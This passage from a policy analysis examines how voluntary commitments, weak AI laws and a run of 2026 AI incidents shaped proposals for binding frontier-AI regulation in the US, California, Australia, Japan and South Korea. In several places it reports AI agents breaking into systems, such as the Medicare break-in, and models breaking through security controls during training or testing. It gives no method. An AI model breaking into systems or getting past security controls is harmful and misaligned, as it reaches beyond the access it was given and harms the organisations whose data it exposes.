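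Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill, which would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release, adopt safety plans, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Senator Ted Cruz's objection alone stopped the bill.

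The same day, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation. He praised the companies' principles and their layers of internal and external review, but did not say what a future law should contain. His response closely matches what the model predicts. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored the bill, doubted that companies heading for some of the largest stock market listings in history would restrain themselves.

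But the accord probably didn't cause the bill's defeat. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported early that morning that separate talks between Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz gave other reasons for objecting to Warner's bill. He thought it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he wanted a role for independent judges and a federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. Unanimous consent is also a poor measure of support, since one objection can block a bill that 99 senators favour.

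Cruz's last demand suggests a more direct kind of substitution, in which a federal law would replace stricter state laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that in mid-September senators were considering a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws. The federal government could be much stricter than California if it used its power to block models, but if it rarely did so, developers could have fewer effective duties than they have now.

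Some supporters of the accord want self-regulation to last. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path toward a self-regulation standard. But Warner promised to keep pushing his bill, which may have a better chance in 2027 because Democrats won control of Congress in November.

Britain has also relied on voluntary arrangements for longer than it planned. In July 2024, its new government said it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models. By the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill, and its AI Security Institute was still testing models that companies chose to share. This voluntary access may have made a law seem less urgent, but the government's wish to attract AI investment would explain the delay equally well.

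### Australia's plan for binding duties

In September 2024, Australia's government published a voluntary AI safety standard and proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, but its national AI plan of December 2025 left the guardrails out. Australia changed course after the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI disclosed in September 2026.

Two months later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a law for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and quickly notify the government of incidents. A new regulator will be able to impose "significant penalties". The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after OpenAI's notice, including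 one to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations.

White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, calls Australia's plan a response to the June break-in. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) connects it to wider unease about a series of hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. It is still only a plan, and 김 notes that the government has yet to decide which companies it will cover and when it will take effect.

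Australia did not need a weak AI statute as a first step, but it did borrow ideas. White's list of duties includes disclosing safety frameworks, which developers invented and California made compulsory. A government that wants to act quickly can copy such rules from abroad, so a weak law in one country could help produce a strict one in another. However, the announcement contains nothing distinctive to the Korean or Japanese laws.

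### Companies that ask for regulation

In the model, companies want to avoid a law, but by late summer several developers were asking for one. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) contrasts their warnings with the reluctance of President Trump and Congress to act.

OpenAI changed its position the most. In August 2025, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom opposing any AI rules that could drive startups out of California. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also gave a large sum to a political group that wants one federal standard instead of separate state laws. On August 23, 2026, about a month after the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI said it would work with California to strengthen SB 53.

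According to 최's *오픈AI, 주(州)별 규제 반대하다 캘리포니아에 AI규제 강화 요구* (2026), OpenAI proposed requiring developers to watch for cases in which a model breaks through security controls during training or testing and exposes another organisation's confidential information. It also proposed requiring them to improve cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Both proposals address the kind of failure OpenAI had just experienced.

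OpenAI may have been acting like DuPont, asking for rules it would have to follow anyway so that its competitors had to follow them too. It may also have been trying to prevent a stricter law, since neither proposal would raise SB 53's fines or require outside audits. Its reaction to a stricter bill would help distinguish these motives. In either case, SB 53 affected what OpenAI asked for. The company praised the law as an important foundation and proposed amendments to it, which is easier than designing a new system.

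Companies that want to restrain themselves might still need a law, because agreeing to slow down together can expose them to antitrust suits. On September 12, Dario Amodei and the heads of three competitors publicly backed slower development. Later that month, four paying subscribers brought a class action in federal court in northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. They argue that a joint slowdown violates antitrust law because subscribers pay the same price while the products improve more slowly.

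The subscribers do not object to each company slowing down on its own, according to 유's *"안전 명목으로 AI 개발 속조조절 담합?"…빅테크 AI 4사, 美서 고소 당했다* (2026). One of their lawyers said AI safety should not depend on private agreements between powerful companies and called for government rules. Amodei had hoped for a limited exemption from antitrust law, but Senator Josh Hawley ruled out giving one to "the most powerful companies in history".

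The court may reject the claim, since public statements of agreement are not necessarily a binding deal. Even so, the suit makes the most valuable kind of self-regulation riskier. Companies can publish frameworks together with little legal risk, but a joint promise to delay new models could lead to large damages. A statute requiring the same delay of everyone would largely remove this problem. The threat of antitrust suits therefore makes it harder for voluntary restraint to replace a law.

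### Weak laws or incidents

Comparing five places helps to separate the effect of weak rules from the effect of incidents:

| Place | Weak measure already in place | Had an AI agent broken into systems there? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Companies' safety frameworks | No | A disclosure law in 2025 |
| Australia | Voluntary safety standard | Yes | A plan for binding duties and significant penalties |
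| Japan | AI Promotion Act | No known case | A draft bill with penalties |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | No known case | Many proposed amendments, with no reported increase in fines |
| United States, federal level | Voluntary commitments | Yes | A blocked bill and another voluntary accord |

California passed SB 53 almost a year before the agent incidents, so a government can turn voluntary practice into law without an accident happening first. But SB 53 required little that was new. Australia's government had shelved mandatory rules while it had a voluntary standard, then returned to them within two months of learning about the break-in, and no change in the standard can explain that timing. Neither the incidents nor years of voluntary commitments had led to a US federal law by early December.

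Japan is the strongest example of a weak law leading to a stricter one, because the review would have taken place even in a year without AI incidents. But the review did not have to recommend penalties. The working group met after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, and its list of risks includes cyberattacks and AI that behaves unexpectedly. The act probably explains why Japan had a committee ready and evidence that companies had refused to cooperate, but the incidents better explain why the committee's proposals were so much stricter than the act.

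The incidents therefore seem to explain most of the timing of the 2026 proposals, and earlier voluntary and weak rules seem to explain much of their content. There is less evidence that weak laws block stricter ones. Malhotra and colleagues' experiments show that modest measures can reduce demand for regulation, and Johnson's remarks show a politician using one for that purpose, but no government is known to have abandoned a stricter AI law because it already had a weak one.

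South Korea could provide a clearer test, since no AI agent is known to have attacked its systems. If the ministry's amendments let the state designate high-risk models and add a serious penalty, the Basic Act will have led to a stronger law without a domestic accident. If the amendments only clarify labels and definitions, and officials cite the existing act as the reason not to go further, that would be the most direct evidence yet that weak laws take the place of stronger ones.
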